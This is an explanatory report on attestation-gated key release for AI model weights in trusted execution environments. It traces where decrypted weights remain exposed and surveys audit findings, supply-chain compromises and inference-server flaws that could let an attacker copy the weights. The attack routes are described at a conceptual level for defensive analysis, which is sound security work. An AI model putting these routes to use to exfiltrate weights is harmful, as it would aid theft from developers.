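# What attestation-gated key release cannot protect once model weights are decrypted

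## How does attestation-gated key release work, and where are the weights afterwards?

Attestation-gated key release is a way to protect an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, while the model runs on computers its developer does not fully trust. The developer encrypts the weights and leaves the decryption key with a separate service, which releases it only to a machine that presents hardware-signed evidence of which software it started. A data center administrator who copies the disks gets encrypted data that is useless without the key. Once an approved machine has the key, it decrypts the weights and keeps them decrypted in memory, because it cannot otherwise compute with them. This encryption therefore protects the weights only until the key is released. Their safety then depends on how well the hardware isolates the running machine and how secure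 the software inside it is.

### Why weights are worth stealing

A model's weights are stored in one or more files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes them as the parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a confidential inference system, notes that the structure of current language models is largely standard and public, so the provider's core intellectual property is in the weight matrices. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes an encrypted model file format, attributes the weights' value to the cost of training and the proprietary data used in it.

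*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer can keep weights on a few secured servers, while research insights are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. This makes weights easier to guard, but it also means that one successful theft takes all of them.

It is less clear how much a thief would gain. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post that is hastily written by its own account, Banerjee gives several motives, including training away a model's safeguards, selling the copy to another state, and obtaining an unreleased model. Banerjee rates the last highest where the model speeds up AI research, but is skeptical of other gains. A thief could hardly undercut the developer's prices, would learn the model's architecture but little about how to train the next one, and would find few buyers if free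 models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. The incentive is therefore strongest for the newest and most capable models. Stolen weights would give a thief the original model, and there is evidence of demand even for imitations. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based firms were copying Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one.

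### Isolation, measurement and attestation

The scheme depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, including the operator's own software. For large models, the TEE is usually a whole virtual machine, called the guest. It runs on a physical server, the host, whose owner controls its operating system, network and power supply. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential-computing hardware, describes how the processor isolates the guest. Each guest has its own short-lived encryption key, and an engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts whatever the guest writes to memory and decrypts whatever it reads back. Programs inside the guest work with unencrypted data, but an administrator who dumps the same memory from the host gets ciphertext. A TEE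 also disables breakpoints, traces and similar debugging features that would let an operator watch the computation.

A remote developer cannot tell from isolation alone what is running inside the guest, so the hardware takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings the guest started with. A hash condenses data of any length into a short string, and even the smallest change in the data produces a different string. A measurement therefore in effect identifies one exact image (the packaged software from which a guest starts) and its configuration.

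How much a measurement covers depends on the design. NVIDIA published a detailed reference architecture in 2026, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*. According to its chapter *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, changing the boot loader, the kernel, a driver, the inference server or any policy-relevant setting alters the measurement, and someone must record and approve the new value before production keys become available again. The template in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* calls for registering the image's SHA-256 digest before the first production release.

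In an attestation, the hardware signs a statement of the measurement so that a remote party can check it. The host relays every message from the guest, so it could easily forge an unsigned statement. Gu and colleagues traced how an NVIDIA accelerator produces its own attestation. The manufacturer burns a unique identity key into each chip. The chip derives a second key from its secret and the measurements of its firmware, then uses that key to sign a report of 64 measurement records. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip up to NVIDIA's root certificate, asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. A mismatch means that the accelerator is not in the expected state. The verifier has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who stole its signing keys could attest to anything.

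### How the key reaches the guest

Developers usually encrypt large files such as model weights with envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a key-encryption key encrypts the data key. The developer can store the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights because neither can be read without the key-encryption key, which stays inside the key-release service. To replace the key-encryption key, the developer re-encrypts only the data key, which is a few dozen bytes long.

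Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and the developer of Claude, sets out the release. With envelope encryption it runs as follows:

1. The guest opens an encrypted connection to the key-release service. The guest has no network access of its own, so programs on the host carry the traffic.
2. The guest presents an attestation, signed by the hardware, which contains a fresh public key. The matching private key stays in the guest's protected memory.
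3. The guest also sends the encrypted data key.
4. The service verifies the attestation and compares it with the release policy, the list of measurements and conditions under which it may give out the key.
5. If everything matches, the service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again to the guest's public key and sends it back.
6. The guest recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

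The data key is encrypted to the guest's fresh public key, so a host that records the whole exchange still cannot unlock it without the guest's private key. The host also cannot substitute its own public key, because the hardware's signature covers the public key too. To prevent the host from replaying an old attestation, the verifier in NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* begins by issuing a nonce, a number used only once. The evidence from the processor, the accelerator and the guest must all include this nonce. The verifier rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware, unknown guest measurements, disabled security features and unapproved accelerator states.

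The service and its policy together form the gate. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a person or program then needs authorization under a policy, rather than knowledge of a key, to decrypt the weights. The gate is therefore only as strict as the policy and the control over who may edit it. The service can run in the developer's cloud account, on a machine the developer owns, or inside a TEE. RAND's two highest security levels, designed against state-backed attackers, call for running it inside a TEE that generates and stores the key itself.

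### A model of one trillion parameters

A model with one trillion parameters is within the range that Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave for the largest models of 2025 (hundreds of billions to a few trillion). At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1 TB, or 8×10<sup>12</sup> bits. The data key that decrypts them has 256 bits, so the weights are about 31 billion times as large as the key.

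The developer serves this model from 50 servers with eight accelerators each. Every server needs the complete model and splits it across its accelerators, with about 125 GB on each. The H100 accelerators that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 GB of memory, so the example assumes a later accelerator with more memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode that assigns up to eight accelerators to a single guest, so one guest can use all the accelerators in a server.

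When the service is up, the gate has released the key at least 50 times, and 400 accelerators hold 50 complete plaintext copies of the weights. An intruder needs to compromise only one server to get a full copy. A thief could instead steal the 32-byte data key, but would also need the 1 TB of ciphertext. The ciphertext may be easier to get than the key, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic accept weaker protection for encrypted weights in storage than for the TEE.

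### Where the weights lie in readable form

The table follows the weights of the example from the developer's own systems to the running server.

| Place | Form of the weights | Amount | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's training and storage systems | Plaintext, unless training took place in a TEE | 1 TB per copy | Until the developer destroys the copy |
| Cloud storage, host disks | Ciphertext | 1 TB per copy | Indefinitely |
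| Guest memory | Plaintext for programs in the guest, ciphertext on the memory chips | Up to 1 TB per server | During loading, or longer if the software keeps a copy |
| Transfer buffer and link to the accelerator | Ciphertext | Blocks in passing | During loading |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the accelerator's package | Plaintext | 125 GB per accelerator | As long as the server runs |

The gate does not cover the first row. A model exists before it is encrypted, so if its training ended on ordinary machines, a readable copy remains there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted version is ready or training the model inside a TEE.

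After decrypting the weights with the data key, the guest encrypts them again to send them to the accelerator, because the link passes through parts of the machine that the host controls. The guest's driver and the accelerator's firmware establish session keys when the guest starts. The driver encrypts each block of data with a session key and places it in a staging buffer in memory outside the guest's protection. The accelerator fetches the block, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory, where a hardware firewall blocks access by the host. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the cipher as AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, a standard method that conceals data and detects tampering. Newer processors and accelerators can encrypt the link itself, which removes the need for the buffer.

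Outside researchers have only partly confirmed this step. Gu and colleagues intercepted transfers between a guest and an H100 and found that the main contents were encrypted on the paths they could inspect, although some of the control data around them was not. They reached no conclusion about the path that ordinary accelerator programs use, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed source. The evidence that this path encrypts the weights is so far mainly NVIDIA's own statement.

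The accelerators in a server also exchange data with each other during inference. This traffic is unencrypted on NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but encrypted on the later Blackwell generation.

Other designs would slightly change where the weights are exposed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one in which the accelerator presents its own attestation and is the only component that can obtain the key. Programs on the processor then pass along ciphertext they cannot read, so the table's entry for plaintext in guest memory no longer applies. They also describe attaching an accelerator without security features to the processor's TEE. In that design the weights cross the link unencrypted, and the two organizations acknowledge that it is not fully secure. In every variant the weights end up readable in the accelerator's memory. They stay there, possibly for weeks in a commercial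 service, until the guest shuts down and the hardware destroys the memory keys.

### Why inference needs plaintext

A language model produces an answer by multiplying its input by one weight matrix after another. The accelerator's arithmetic units need the unencrypted weights for this, and every new word or word fragment requires another pass through them. A server that encrypted the weights again between passes would have to decrypt them many times a second with a key it held itself, so re-encryption would do little to stop an intruder in the guest.

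Homomorphic encryption could in principle avoid decrypting the weights, because it lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique was not yet usable at the scale and speed that inference requires. *CryptoTensors* reports that a fully encrypted pass through a model of about 100 million parameters takes several minutes.

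Progress since then has been quick. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented Themis, an open-source system for inference on encrypted prompts. It ran a model of eight billion parameters on an encrypted input of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in 366 seconds on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a model and input of the same size on one H100, and 21.6 seconds on eight accelerators of another type. Without encryption, an H100 needs about five milliseconds to read the model's 16 GB (two bytes per parameter) from memory and roughly another five for the arithmetic. Even at 94.5 seconds, encryption slows the pass on a single H100 by a factor of about ten thousand, and the model is 125 times smaller than the one in the example.

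These systems also encrypt the user's prompt rather than the weights, which the server holds in plaintext. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. A server could hold encrypted weights instead, which *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) lists as one of the two common settings, but this takes more computation. Once the first encrypted matrix has acted on the input, the intermediate result is also ciphertext, so each later layer has to multiply ciphertext by ciphertext. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) singles out that operation as especially computationally intensive. At the end of 2026, serving a frontier model therefore still requires plaintext weights in the accelerator.

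### What NVIDIA's reference architecture leaves out

NVIDIA's 2026 architecture uses attestation-gated key release on the customer's premises, where the developer trusts the operator least. A company that wants to keep its data in-house runs a proprietary model on its own hardware, and the developer delivers that model fully encrypted. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI as users of its confidential-computing technology for this purpose. Elsewhere, NVIDIA writes that the biggest risk for a model provider is that the infrastructure's owner steals the weights.

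The design answers that risk. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, it protects against a host administrator who reads guest memory, an attacker who takes unencrypted weights from a disk, the extraction of keys from a virtual machine's usual secret stores, and debugging tools that someone attaches to the guest. The operator can still cut the power or block the network, which interrupts the service but reveals nothing. The same chapter then lists what the design does not protect against:

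- **A malicious guest image.** NVIDIA has in mind an image from the model provider, which would endanger mainly the customer's data. The weights are in equal danger if an outsider tampers with the provider's build system, since a corrupted image with an approved measurement receives the key like any other.
- **Vulnerable inference code.** The program that answers requests can read the weights. An attacker who takes control of it through a bug can read them too.
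- **Logging by the application.** Approved software may write the contents of requests and answers to its logs. This exposes users' data first of all, and the weights only if the software logs parts of its memory.
- **A compromised attestation or key-release administrator.** Someone who can change the reference values or the release policy can have the key released to a guest of their own choosing.
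- **Side channels.** Timing, memory access patterns and other physical effects of a computation can reveal information to an observer who never reads the protected memory itself.
- **Physical attack.** NVIDIA's white paper of 2025 was somewhat more confident here. It counted protection against interposers, small circuit boards that an attacker places on a memory or accelerator connection to watch the traffic, among the design's goals, and excluded only "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues likewise treat direct probing of HBM as out of scope.

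## Does a valid attestation mean that the approved software is safe?

No, a valid attestation proves only that a guest started from a particular image with particular settings on genuine hardware. The image may still have bugs, leak data or contain malicious code added before the hardware measured the image. The key-release service checks only whether the measurement is on its list. People decided earlier, when they built, examined and approved the image, whether to trust the software with the key.

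The measurement also dates from when the guest started. If one of the 50 servers in the example runs for three weeks and an intruder takes over its inference server on day ten, it still reports the original measurement on the last day. Requesting a new attestation with a new nonce does not reveal the intrusion, because the nonce shows only that the hardware signed the report recently, not that the measurement is recent.

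### Two audits of a deployed system

The most detailed public evidence on the quality of approved images comes from Private Processing, Meta's service for summarizing WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. The user's phone checks the attestation and sends the messages only if the measurement is approved, much as a key-release service checks it before releasing the key to model weights. Meta hired two security companies to examine the system before launch. Trail of Bits reported 28 findings in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group reported 21 in *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

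| | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks | 115 person-days |
| High severity | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 14 |
| Informational | 12 | 4 |
| Fixed by the end of the review | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Not fixed, or risk accepted | 8 | 5 |

The two teams' severity ratings are hard to compare. Both teams examined the same unmeasured settings file. Hess and colleagues rated the problem high because they found a way to run code through the file, while Bakos Lang and colleagues saw mainly unverified network addresses and rated it low. Hess and colleagues rated the problem of old images remaining valid as "informational", but Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it "medium".

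Many of the findings concern users' anonymity and have no bearing on weights. The findings about the guest image do apply to weights, because anyone who can run code with full privileges in a guest can read any messages or weights in its memory. The overall verdict was fairly favorable, and Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could read messages during normal processing. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) attributes the problems to implementation and deployment, not to the idea of a TEE, but predicts that other deployments will repeat them.

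### Ordinary bugs

An image can be unsafe even if nobody intended harm. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bugs in the code that parses outside data may let an attacker run code in the guest by sending malformed input. An attacker on the host can supply such input by posing as a server that the guest is trying to reach, because the host relays the guest's traffic.

Software can also leak secrets without an attacker. LiteLLM, which develops an open-source gateway of the same name for accessing many AI models, described such a case in March 2026. When a customer's own safety filter returned the complete request, the gateway logged the filter's response, including API keys in plain text. Anyone with access to those logs could read the keys. An attestation of a guest running this version would still have been valid.

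Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta's guest automatically activated any network card the host presented. The guest did not need these cards, but a malicious program inside it could have used one to send data out. Meta blocked the cards. Hess and colleagues had examined the same system in February 2025, and their 28 findings do not include this flaw, so even a thorough audit can miss a bug that another team finds. They did find outdated versions of two encryption libraries with publicly known vulnerabilities, but did not think any of these would expose keys or user data.

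### Compromised dependencies

An inference image contains a lot of third-party code, including an operating system, a language interpreter such as Python, and libraries for networking and machine learning. If an attacker corrupts one of these packages at its source, the developer builds an image that contains the malicious code and approves it.

On October 21, 2026, an attacker exposed LiteLLM's users to this risk by publishing version 1.107.0 of the gateway with malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for remote control. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the version was available for about two hours on the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python packages. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues,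 2026) traces the theft to start-up hooks, code that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware was active even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

This matters for weights because much inference software is written in Python. If an image included LiteLLM for some side task, the malware would also have started when the inference server, which reads the weights, started. The known malware looked for credentials, and by October 26 no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach. But if a developer had built an image with LiteLLM 1.107.0 and approved its measurement, the gate would have released the key to that image.

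Attackers had already compromised the same package in March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* reports that the malicious versions from that month were online for about 40 minutes. Both attacks were discovered within hours, so a developer who admitted only package versions at least a week old would not have built the malicious versions into an image. This waiting period also delays security fixes by a week unless someone makes exceptions for them, and it doesn't protect against malicious code that stays hidden for months.

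### Compromised build machines

The October attack compromised LiteLLM's own build and release system. Martin reports that the company had accidentally published a key to an internal tool in May, then removed the file containing it but never revoked the key. The attacker used the key to get into the tool and take an access token that gave control over all of the company's code repositories.

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after the March attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated test environments, a separate repository for releases, and signatures on all release images. In October the pipeline still "built, signed and published" the malicious version, according to the company. A signature proves which pipeline produced a file, so it does not protect against someone who controls the pipeline. Approved measurements have the same weakness if the build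 system registers them automatically.

Hess and colleagues described how this could have happened at Meta. Engineers compiled the guest's bootloader by hand and put it in internal storage, where the build process fetched it. The bootloader checks the operating system's kernel and start-up files against known 32-byte hashes. In the auditors' scenario, an engineer replaces it with a version that compares only the first four bytes of each hash. The engineer does this during a legitimate update, so that colleagues expect the measurement to change and approve the new one. Forging a file that matches all 32 bytes is infeasible, but matching four takes about four billion attempts on average, which one computer can manage. The engineer could then start an approved guest with their own start-up files.

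The auditors rated this finding high severity because one person could have made the change without a second reviewer or a permanent record, and tests of normal behavior would not have detected it. Meta has since introduced automated builds that verify where each component comes from. Hess and colleagues consider the problem partly resolved.

An attacker can also compromise the software through the tools on the build machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about TEE software whose build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with sufficient access to the network could have replaced those tools with ones that insert malware into every image.

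### Inputs outside the measurement

A guest needs some information that differs from server to server or changes often, such as network addresses, certificates and a description of the hardware. If this information were part of the image, every change would produce a new measurement. Designers therefore tend to let the host supply it separately, so the guest takes in data from the party it is supposed to be protected against.

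Meta's guest read a settings file from a virtual disk that the host provided and no measurement covered. Hess and colleagues found that an attacker with access to the host could add a setting that made the guest load any program the attacker chose, with full privileges. The image did not change, so the attestation stayed valid.

The second flaw concerned ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to the operating system and can contain small programs for operating it. A malicious host could add a table describing a fake device, and the guest would run the attacker's program at startup. That program could read and write the guest's memory, and the auditors demonstrated a write in a test guest. They rated both flaws high in severity and medium in difficulty.

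Trail of Bits concludes that a guest must either measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile. Meta did both. A new bootloader now verifies the ACPI tables, and any tampering with them changes the measurement. The settings change too often to be measured, so the guest validates them instead. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, it accepts only a fixed list of names, with values of at most 50 characters, limited to letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. This validation works only if its rules are right, and any new input will need its own rules.

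Hess and colleagues also recommended a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in many computers, which can extend measurement to components that load later in the start-up process. This narrows the gap between what is measured at start-up and what runs afterwards, but does not close it, because an attacker can exploit a bug in a running program entirely within its memory, without loading any file that the virtual TPM would measure.

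Model files are also inputs. Meta stored its models in Python's pickle format, which can contain executable code along with the model's weights. A manipulated file could therefore have run code in the guest as soon as the guest loaded it. The auditors recommended a loader that accepts only weights and, in the longer term, a format that cannot contain code, and Meta resolved the finding.

The guest did compare model files with published hashes, but the check had two weaknesses. First, the hash covered the files' contents but not their names, so an insider could have rearranged them to make the guest read one file in place of another. Meta has not changed this and points to its other safeguards. Second, when auditors altered a file so that the comparison failed, the guest printed an error message and started its main service anyway. By contrast, NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires that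 any mismatch in the attestation evidence stop the release of the key in its own architecture. Meta corrected the start-up order.

### Old images with known flaws

Fixing a bug produces a new image with a new measurement, but the old image still exists. As long as its measurement stays on the approved list, an attacker can run the old image and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). The attacker needs a copy of the old image, hardware that the release policy accepts and a working exploit for the bug. Images are normally not secret, and the bug may also be public after it is fixed. The old image produces a valid attestation, so the gate releases the key as its policy prescribes.

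Phones using Meta's system accepted any measurement with a valid signature from Cloudflare, the outside company that publishes the approved measurements, no matter how old the signature was. Bakos Lang and colleagues, who audited the system, warned that an attacker could have kept using a vulnerable image until Meta changed the app, and that change can take up to three months to reach users' devices. Approvals now expire after 90 days, whereas the auditors had mentioned about one week as a common limit for certificates in a similar setting.

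Even with an age limit, several older images can remain valid at once. If a developer releases an image every two weeks and approvals last 90 days, then on the day of a release the new image and its six predecessors are all valid, unless someone revokes the older ones individually. A flaw that the developer fixed in the newest image may be present in all six older ones.

The developer of a proprietary model can close this gap faster than Meta could. Meta had to change the behavior of millions of phones, whereas a key-release service has one list, and removing a measurement from it takes effect with the next request. The difficulty is organizational, because operators have a reason to keep the previous version approved in case an update fails, and replacing the image on 50 servers takes time. Removing a measurement also doesn't take the key away from guests that already have it, and it doesn't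 help if an attacker has already used the old image to copy the weights.

### What the remedies leave open

**Source audits** are the only remedy here that addresses the quality of the software. The two audits of Private Processing led to 32 complete fixes, counting overlaps twice. Yet both left out much of the software that handles the model, including some of the components that matter most to a developer worried about weights. Hess and colleagues did not review the firmware and drivers from AMD and NVIDIA or comprehensively analyze the open-source software that runs Meta's Llama models. Bakos Lang and colleagues excluded dependencies and did not examine supply-chain attacks in depth.

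Outside auditors cannot inspect some components at all. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted inference service, acknowledges that parts of the firmware from hardware vendors and cloud platforms are closed source. Attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and identify its version, but customers cannot inspect it as they can Cohere's own code.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Between the compromises of March and October 2026, LiteLLM's version number rose from 1.82 to 1.107, which is more than three feature releases a month for a single package. Nobody can repeat an audit like that of Hess and colleagues at that rate, because it took six consultants about four weeks. Developers can instead audit only the changes since the last approved version, which is much less work but makes it easier to miss a flaw in how old and new code interact.

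**Reproducible builds** let auditors check that the image the guest runs was built from the source code they read. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, so several parties can build the image independently and compare hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the program to packaging the final image. Where this is not possible, they suggest specialized tools that compare a finished program with its source.

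Two of the flaws in Meta's system illustrate what such a comparison can and cannot detect. In the bootloader scenario, the source code compares 32 bytes and the manipulated program compares four, so an outsider who compiled the source would get a different file from the one in use and discover the manipulation. The comparison would not have revealed the flaw involving the unmeasured settings file, because the instruction to read that file was in the start-up files from which Meta built the image. Even with a reproducible build, anyone who rebuilt the image would have obtained the same measurement and the same vulnerability.

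Rebuilding also doesn't expose a malicious dependency named in the build instructions. Anyone who had followed instructions specifying LiteLLM 1.107.0 while it was available would have built the same infected image. A corrupted compiler can also go unnoticed if everyone who repeats the build uses it.

**Minimal images** reduce the amount of code that can be wrong. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries needed to load and run the model. They also note that the program in the guest can be generic. If it loads any model the developer encrypts, the developer can introduce a new model without changing the image, so each audit stays valid for longer. Even a minimal image still contains a lot of code, because the guest needs a kernel, accelerator drivers and an inference library, all complex programs with access to the weights or to the memory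 that holds them.

**Public logs** of approved measurements make it harder to approve an image in secret. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system in which the phone compares the guest's measurement with a third party's records. One group of auditors, Hess and colleagues, called these records an append-only ledger, meaning that nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. But another group, Bakos Lang and colleagues, found only signed entries on Cloudflare's server, without the cryptographic structure that would make deletions visible. Hess and colleagues also found that the phones accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored, a high-severity flaw that Meta fixed.

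Even a flawless log only shows that someone with the right to approve images approved this one. Outsiders must then examine the image, which takes time. Hess and colleagues describe Meta's standard as "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may be present for a while, provided that somebody is likely to discover it. The likelihood of discovery can deter a company that would otherwise read its users' messages for years. The standard protects model weights less well, because a thief needs a malicious image to run only long enough to copy them once.

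## If an attacker takes over the running guest, does the gate still help?

The gate does little for weights that the guest has already decrypted. The key-release service approves or denies a guest's request for the key, usually at startup, and does not control what happens in the guest afterwards. An attacker who takes over the guest later can read the weights without contacting the service. The service can still refuse to release further keys, such as the one for the developer's next model.

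### How a break-in exposes the weights

On its tenth day of operation, one of the 50 servers in the example receives a deliberately malformed image from an outsider with an ordinary customer account. The inference server (the program that receives requests, runs the model and returns answers) has a bug in its image decoder that lets the outsider run their own code inside the program. The guest's operating system treats that code as part of the inference server and gives it the same rights.

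Memory encryption does not stop an outsider who has taken over the guest, because the processor decrypts the guest's memory for any program running there, including the outsider's. The accelerator's hardware firewall does not help either, since it blocks the host but accepts commands from the guest. A program can copy its own data back from the accelerator, so the outsider's code can copy the 125 GB of weights from each of the eight accelerators and assemble the complete model.

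Isolation also makes the intruder harder to find. On an ordinary server, security software on the host can inspect a virtual machine's memory, but a TEE prevents this by design. The developer has to either check the guest's network traffic for signs of a break-in or run monitoring software inside the guest, where an intruder with full privileges can switch it off.

### What reaches the guest from outside

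Customers send prompts, images, videos and documents, and almost every format needs its own parser. Even a list of numbers can be dangerous. *Critical vLLM Flaw Puts AI Systems at Risk of Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2025) reported a flaw in how vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, handled prompt embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts text. Customers could also submit embeddings directly, and any customer with access to the server's interface could crash it with malicious ones and might have been able to run code in it.

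Some attacks work before the first request arrives. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807* describes another vLLM flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, that let anyone who could alter the model's folder run code while the server was starting. In a gated system, the host supplies that folder. Encryption with tamper detection protects the weight files in it, but the guest also has to check any configuration files supplied with them. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates software flaw disclosure, reported a similar problem in SGLang, another open-source inference server, where a malicious model could run code and give an attacker access to data.

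The guest also looks up network addresses, contacts the key-release service and downloads the encrypted weights, all through the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a hostile host could tamper with unencrypted address lookups. If the guest also failed to check certificates properly, the host could pose as the key-release service and manipulate the exchange. The host could also attack through the disks. Trail of Bits disclosed vulnerabilities in confidential-computing systems that use LUKS2, a common disk encryption format for Linux. An attacker with access to the disks could extract confidential data and change the stored data.

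Finally, developers have often trusted the messages that parts of an inference system send each other. In November 2025, The Hacker News reported that the security company Oligo had found the same error in inference software from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, as well as in vLLM and SGLang. The software unpacked incoming messages with pickle, the code-carrying format in which Meta had stored its models, and the error had spread because projects copied from each other. In 2026, CERT/CC described an SGLang component that accepted such messages over the network without authentication. In the example, each model fits in one guest, so these messages don't have to leave it. A model spread over several servers has to send messages across a network that the host's operator controls, and one compromised server may then be able to attack the others.

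### Flaws in three inference servers

Security researchers have found serious flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server, and in vLLM and SGLang.

| | Triton | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | August 4, 2025 | February 2, 2026 | July 30, 2026 |
| Severity | Two flaws high, one medium | Critical (9.8 out of 10) | High (7.5 out of 10) |
| What an attacker needed | Network access, no login | Network access, no login, and a model that accepts video | Network access to a server without API keys |
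| Possible result | Control of the server | Control of the server | A copy of all the weights |
| Fix at publication | Yes | Yes | No |

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an outsider could combine three flaws to take over the server, and lists theft of "proprietary and expensive AI models" first among the consequences. The flaws are more dangerous together than their individual ratings, reported by SecurityWeek, suggest. Wiz informed NVIDIA on May 15, 2025, and NVIDIA published the fix 81 days later. On August 20, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described another Triton flaw, from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. This flaw also required no login and, combined with others, let an attacker run code with full privileges.

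The vLLM flaw was partly in a video decoder that vLLM used through another library. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, an attacker only had to send a link to a malicious video. OX Security expected a complete takeover of the server and theft of data, but did not mention models specifically. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it described the flaw.

Updating vLLM itself was simple, but other companies build it into their own products. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists three Red Hat products that the flaw could affect. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the entry in the US national vulnerability database, shows that Red Hat added three more security advisories on June 29, 2026, almost five months after the disclosure. A developer who builds an image from such a product has to wait for the supplier's update before replacing the image.

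In SGLang, an attacker could obtain the weights without taking over the server. SGLang can broadcast weights to other machines, and an outsider could trigger this over the network if the operator had not set any API keys (passwords for programs). CERT/CC states that attackers could take all the model weights this way, and published the flaw along with five others after failing to coordinate a fix with the project.

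INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) gives this flaw a severity score of 7.5, which is lower than the vLLM flaw's. The scoring system rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, and copying the weights harms only confidentiality. A developer who fixed the highest-scoring flaws first would therefore fix the vLLM flaw before this one, even though this one is the most direct route to the weights.

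Wiz, OX Security and CERT/CC describe what an attacker could do, not thefts that happened, and their findings aren't specific to TEEs. A TEE would not block the attacks on Triton and vLLM, because the malicious requests come in through the interface that customers use. It might hinder the SGLang attack if the host's programs forwarded traffic only to approved destinations, but this would depend on the network configuration, not on memory encryption or the gate.

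### Reducing the ways in

Developers can leave the shell (the program that accepts typed commands) and remote login out of the image. An intruder then cannot use a stolen administrator password to enter the guest, and has fewer tools once inside. But this would not have prevented any of the three attacks, because code already running inside the inference server can read the server's memory without a shell or a login.

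Closing unneeded ports and switching off unneeded functions would have helped more. CERT/CC recommends keeping SGLang's interfaces away from untrusted networks and disabling unused ones, which would have made the broadcast function unreachable. OX Security advised operators who could not update vLLM immediately to switch off video models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the list of services the guest may contact also needs updating with each new image. Otherwise, the guest keeps permission to reach services it no longer uses.

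The port for customers' requests has to stay open, so the guest should reveal as little as possible through it. In both Triton and vLLM, error messages gave users internal details about the server's memory that made the rest of the attack easier. Operating systems place data at random memory addresses so that an attacker has to guess where it is. NVD estimates that the leak in vLLM reduced the number of guesses from four billion to about eight. Generic error messages remove this help, and little is lost because the guest can keep the details in an internal log.

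### Separating user input from the weights

A developer can also divide the software so the code that parses customers' files cannot read the weights. An attacker who takes over the video decoder then gets the videos it is processing but still has to break into the program that holds the model.

The attack on Triton shows where such a division can fail. Triton already runs models in a separate process, which exchanges data with the rest of the server through shared memory. According to Wiz, the server did not check whether a memory region named in a request belonged to the user or was reserved for internal use, so an attacker could read and change the data passing between the two processes. Triton's designers divided the server mainly for flexibility and speed, but a division meant for security would have to treat every message from the parsing side as hostile.

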